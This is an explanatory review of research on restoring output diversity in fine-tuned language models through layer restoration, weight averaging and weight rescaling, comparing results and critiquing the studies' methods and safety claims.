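A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restore one run of consecutive layers in a tuned model to their base weights and leave the rest unchanged. They call this Selective Layer Restoration.

The difficulty is choosing the block. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which allows about 500 different blocks, and having each one write and judge hundreds of stories would be expensive. The researchers instead use a cheap substitute task, Constrained Random Character. It consists of 40 prompts that ask for a random digit or letter within a range, such as an integer from 0 to 5. Each answer is a single token, so software can read the probabilities directly without sampling:

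1. Validity is the total probability of the allowed characters, averaged over the prompts.
2. Diversity is the entropy of the probabilities among the allowed characters, also averaged.
3. The search tries every block, discards those with validity below 90% of the tuned model's, and keeps the one with the highest diversity.

Suppose the tuned model puts 99% of its probability on the six allowed digits, but 90% of that share goes to one digit and 2% to each of the others. Its effective number of answers is 1.6. Validity must be at least 89%, so a block that raises the effective number to 4 with 92% validity is acceptable, but one that raises it to 5 with 85% validity is not.

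The search took between 30 minutes and an hour per model on one GPU. It chose 6 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B (layers 12 to 17, counting from zero), 16 of the 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B (12 to 27), and 11 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B (17 to 27). The researchers also used the substitute task to choose the shares for an averaged model, then tested both repairs on other tasks without further adjustment.

### Stories, open questions and mathematics

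For creative writing, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. All their experiments used min-p with a threshold of 0.1. The table gives mean embedding distance, with an AI judge's quality score in brackets. The quality score is out of 15 for jokes and 200 for poems and stories. The first three columns are at temperature 1.

| Task | Tuned | Averaged | Restored | Tuned, temperature 1.5 | Restored, temperature 1.5 |
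|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, jokes | 0.25 (12.6) | 0.30 (12.1) | 0.33 (12.8) | 0.32 (12.6) | 0.41 (12.8) |
| Llama, poems | 0.14 (79) | 0.15 (76) | 0.24 (75) | 0.17 (82) | 0.28 (82) |
| Llama, stories | 0.27 (93) | 0.30 (88) | 0.37 (91) | 0.31 (103) | 0.41 (103) |
| Qwen, jokes | 0.10 (11.6) | 0.22 (11.3) | 0.19 (11.6) | 0.12 (11.5) | 0.29 (11.6) |
| Qwen, poems | 0.15 (88) | 0.18 (71) | 0.19 (88) | 0.18 (90) | 0.23 (89) |
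| Gemma, jokes | 0.21 (12.0) | 0.19 (11.6) | 0.29 (11.5) | 0.28 (11.9) | 0.33 (11.3) |
| Gemma, poems | 0.13 (104) | 0.14 (100) | 0.17 (101) | 0.18 (107) | 0.24 (105) |
| Gemma, stories | 0.29 (123) | 0.33 (118) | 0.36 (118) | 0.32 (130) | 0.41 (136) |

Qwen's stories are missing because the paper repeats the diversity scores for its poems in that row. (Gemma's averaged jokes and Qwen's restored jokes also share the same mean and standard deviation, so one of those entries may be a copying error.)

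Restoration increased diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered quality by 2.1%. Averaging usually increased diversity less and lowered quality more, especially in Qwen's poems. In the sample outputs, the tuned Llama model was asked for a joke three times and always told the same one about Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. The restored model told that joke once, then one about a fake noodle and one about scientists who don't trust atoms, all of which are stock jokes.

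The researchers also drew 128 answers to each of 40 questions with many correct answers, such as the name of a US national park. The share of the correct answers that appeared at least once rose from 20% to 46% in Llama, from 9% to 23% in Qwen, and from 10% to 31% in Gemma. At least 97% of the restored models' answers were still correct.

The gains on GSM8K look even larger. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@64.

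| Model | Tuned | Averaged | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5%, 66% | 14%, 80% | 15%, 95% |
| Qwen | 7%, 73% | 28%, 77% | 32%, 91% |
| Gemma | 1%, 26% | 8%, 44% | 21%, 84% |

However, Zhang, Wang and Soh built each test from 100 questions that the tuned model gets wrong when it always chooses its most probable token. Almost any model that makes different mistakes would do better on such a set, even if it were no better at mathematics overall. The results therefore show that restoration lets the model reach other solutions, but not that it improves accuracy on ordinary questions. The comparison with averaging is fairer, though an averaged model may share more of the tuned model's mistakes.

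None of these tables includes the base model, so they do not reveal what fraction of the lost variety came back.

### Restoration against temperature and prompting

The researchers repeated some tests at temperature 1.5 and with verbalized sampling, so we can compare the three kinds of repair on the same models and questions. The next table gives the share of correct answers found on the open questions, with the share of replies that were correct in brackets. Every row is based on 128 answers per question, requested four at a time for verbalized sampling.

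| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 20% (99%) | 9% (100%) | 10% (99%) |
| Temperature 1.5 | 33% (98%) | 12% (99%) | 17% (99%) |
| Verbalized sampling | 37% (95%) | 25% (98%) | 19% (93%) |
| Restored layers | 46% (97%) | 23% (98%) | 31% (98%) |
| Restored layers, temperature 1.5 | 62% (95%) | 41% (96%) | 51% (98%) |
| Restored layers, verbalized sampling | 64% (92%) | 32% (97%) | 36% (92%) |

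Llama and Gemma found the most answers with restoration alone, while Qwen found slightly more with the prompt alone. Raising the temperature alone helped least in all three models. It helped much more after restoration, adding 16 to 20 percentage points, compared with 4 to 13 in the tuned models. This fits the idea that raising the temperature works better when the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the others is smaller.

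Raising the temperature compared better with restoration in creative writing. The tuned models at temperature 1.5 came close to the restored models at temperature 1 on several tasks, and beat them on Gemma's poems. For Llama's poems, though, restoration added about four times as much variety as the higher temperature. The judge scored the tuned models' poems and stories higher at temperature 1.5 than at temperature 1, perhaps because its criteria include surprise. Only one higher temperature was tested, so the tuned models might have gained more from a different setting.

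### Averaging early and late checkpoints

Averaging can also work without the base model if the developer saved copies of the weights during fine-tuning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger $k$ peaked early and then fell. They then took an equal average of the weights saved after the first pass and those saved later in training. The averaged models had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one.

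They explain the fall in pass@k by looking at how a model's error rate varies between problems. If $e$ is the chance of failing a problem in one attempt, then averaged over all problems,

$$\text{pass@2} = 1 - \big(\bar{e}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(e)\big)$$

If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its mean error is 0.5, the variance of its error across problems is zero, and pass@2 is 75%. A model that always solves one problem and never solves the other has the same mean error, but the variance is 0.25 and pass@2 is 50%. Collapse pushes a model towards the second case, because a collapsed model repeats the same answer whether it is right or wrong. For larger $k$, a similar expression in the mean and variance gives an upper limit on pass@k.

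Raising the temperature reduces the variance but increases the mean error, and min-p did not remove this trade-off. Averaging the checkpoints reduced both the variance and the mean error. On GSM8K, none of the ordinary Gemma checkpoints reached the pass@k of the final averaged model at any temperature tested from 0.7 to 1.6. On MATH-500, the averaged model was 5% to 7% better when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several attempts. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which needed less data to improve it.

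In the same study, ordinary sampling missed many correct answers that the Qwen model could still produce. At the last checkpoint, two attempts included a correct answer 55% of the time, even with the best temperature and cut-off, while the model's two most common answers included the correct one 73% of the time. Ordinary sampling did worse because repeated samples often gave the same wrong answer. Finding a model's most common answers takes many samples, so the 73% figure is a measure of what decoding could achieve rather than the result of a low-compute repair.

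Most of these experiments used very small models trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general reasoning data and tested it on 30 competition problems. Pass@k never fell in that case, although its growth slowed, and averaging still improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

### Do particular layers cause the collapse?

Zhang, Wang and Soh conclude that mode collapse appears to be localized to specific layers. As evidence, they compared restoring the chosen block with restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of each model. In Llama, the share of correct answers found was 46% with the chosen block restored. Restoring the first six layers left it at 20%, and restoring the last six raised it to 27% but lowered the share of replies that were correct to 90%. The pattern was the same in Gemma, with 31% for the chosen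 block, 9% for the first layers and 23% for the last.

For Qwen, the chosen block runs from layer 12 to layer 27, the last layer, so restoring it should produce the same model as restoring the last 16 layers. But the paper reports that 98% of replies were correct with the chosen block and 70% with the last 16 layers, so it must describe at least one of the two models wrongly.

The results for Llama and Gemma show that the choice of layers affects the repair, but they don't establish where the damage occurred. Suppose fine-tuning makes one answer's logit 6 higher than another's, with three layers each contributing 2. The first answer is then about 400 times as likely as the second. Restoring any one of those layers reduces the gap to 4 and the ratio to about 55. Because this increases variety, each layer would look responsible, although all three contributed equally. Restoring a middle layer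 may also weaken a signal that fine-tuning created in an earlier layer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show that the edited part was necessary for a behaviour, or that it was the best place to intervene. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier research had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from earlier tokens. The same simple edit did little at randomly chosen heads, which suggested that the 16 were special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked as well. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of them each matched fine-tuning across all the heads.

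The comparison isn't exact, because layer restoration is a more constrained edit whose new weights must come from the base model. A better test would be to copy the chosen layers from the tuned model into the base model. If layers 12 to 17 cause the collapse in Llama, this should make the base model's answers much less varied. Zhang, Wang and Soh do not report that experiment.

### Rescaling weights without the base model

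Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, alter a finished model using only its own weights. They run it on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on plain ones, such as "Be precise". They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal passing through it. They then scale up the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones.

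The experiments covered six assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In lists of unrelated words, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output before the change to its weights and about 15% after it. The effect on longer answers was much smaller. Similarity between a model's answers fell by 2.4% when it suggested unusual uses for objects and by 5.5% when it designed game-show challenges. Human raters found the answers more original, but the suggested uses became less practical.

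The change also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about three percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect the weights that mattered for MMLU, accuracy fell slightly further. Either the same weights serve both abilities, or this way of ranking weights cannot separate them.

### Larger models, safety and closed weights

Zhang, Wang and Soh tested layer restoration only on models with up to 9 billion parameters, so whether it works in larger ones is unknown. Hu and colleagues averaged models with up to 27 billion parameters and found that gains in exam accuracy grew with size, but they ran NoveltyBench only on the 12-billion-parameter model. Testing larger models matters because *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that larger assistants give less varied responses.

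A more immediate concern is that averaging can weaken safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, the tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86 and its base model 43. A mixture with only 10% base weights scored 58, losing about two thirds of the difference. With the same mixture, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 83 to 58, slightly below its base model's 60, which contradicts Hu and colleagues' statement that no averaged model is less safe than the base model. They also argue that averaging adds no new risk because the base models are already public, but an averaged model follows instructions better than its base model and so could be more useful to someone with harmful aims. Zhang, Wang and Soh report no safety tests, and nobody knows whether the layers that restore variety also contain much of the safety training.

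Users of closed models cannot average weights or restore layers because they don't have either set of weights. The developers have both and could run the same search before releasing a model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, and further training can bring back variety, as it did in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

Such training recovers different behaviours depending on its target. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 mini, to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over group loyalty. The models soon chose that side almost every time by default. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. Fine-tuning them only to match answers to views restored much of this ability, but their default answers stayed mostly one-sided.
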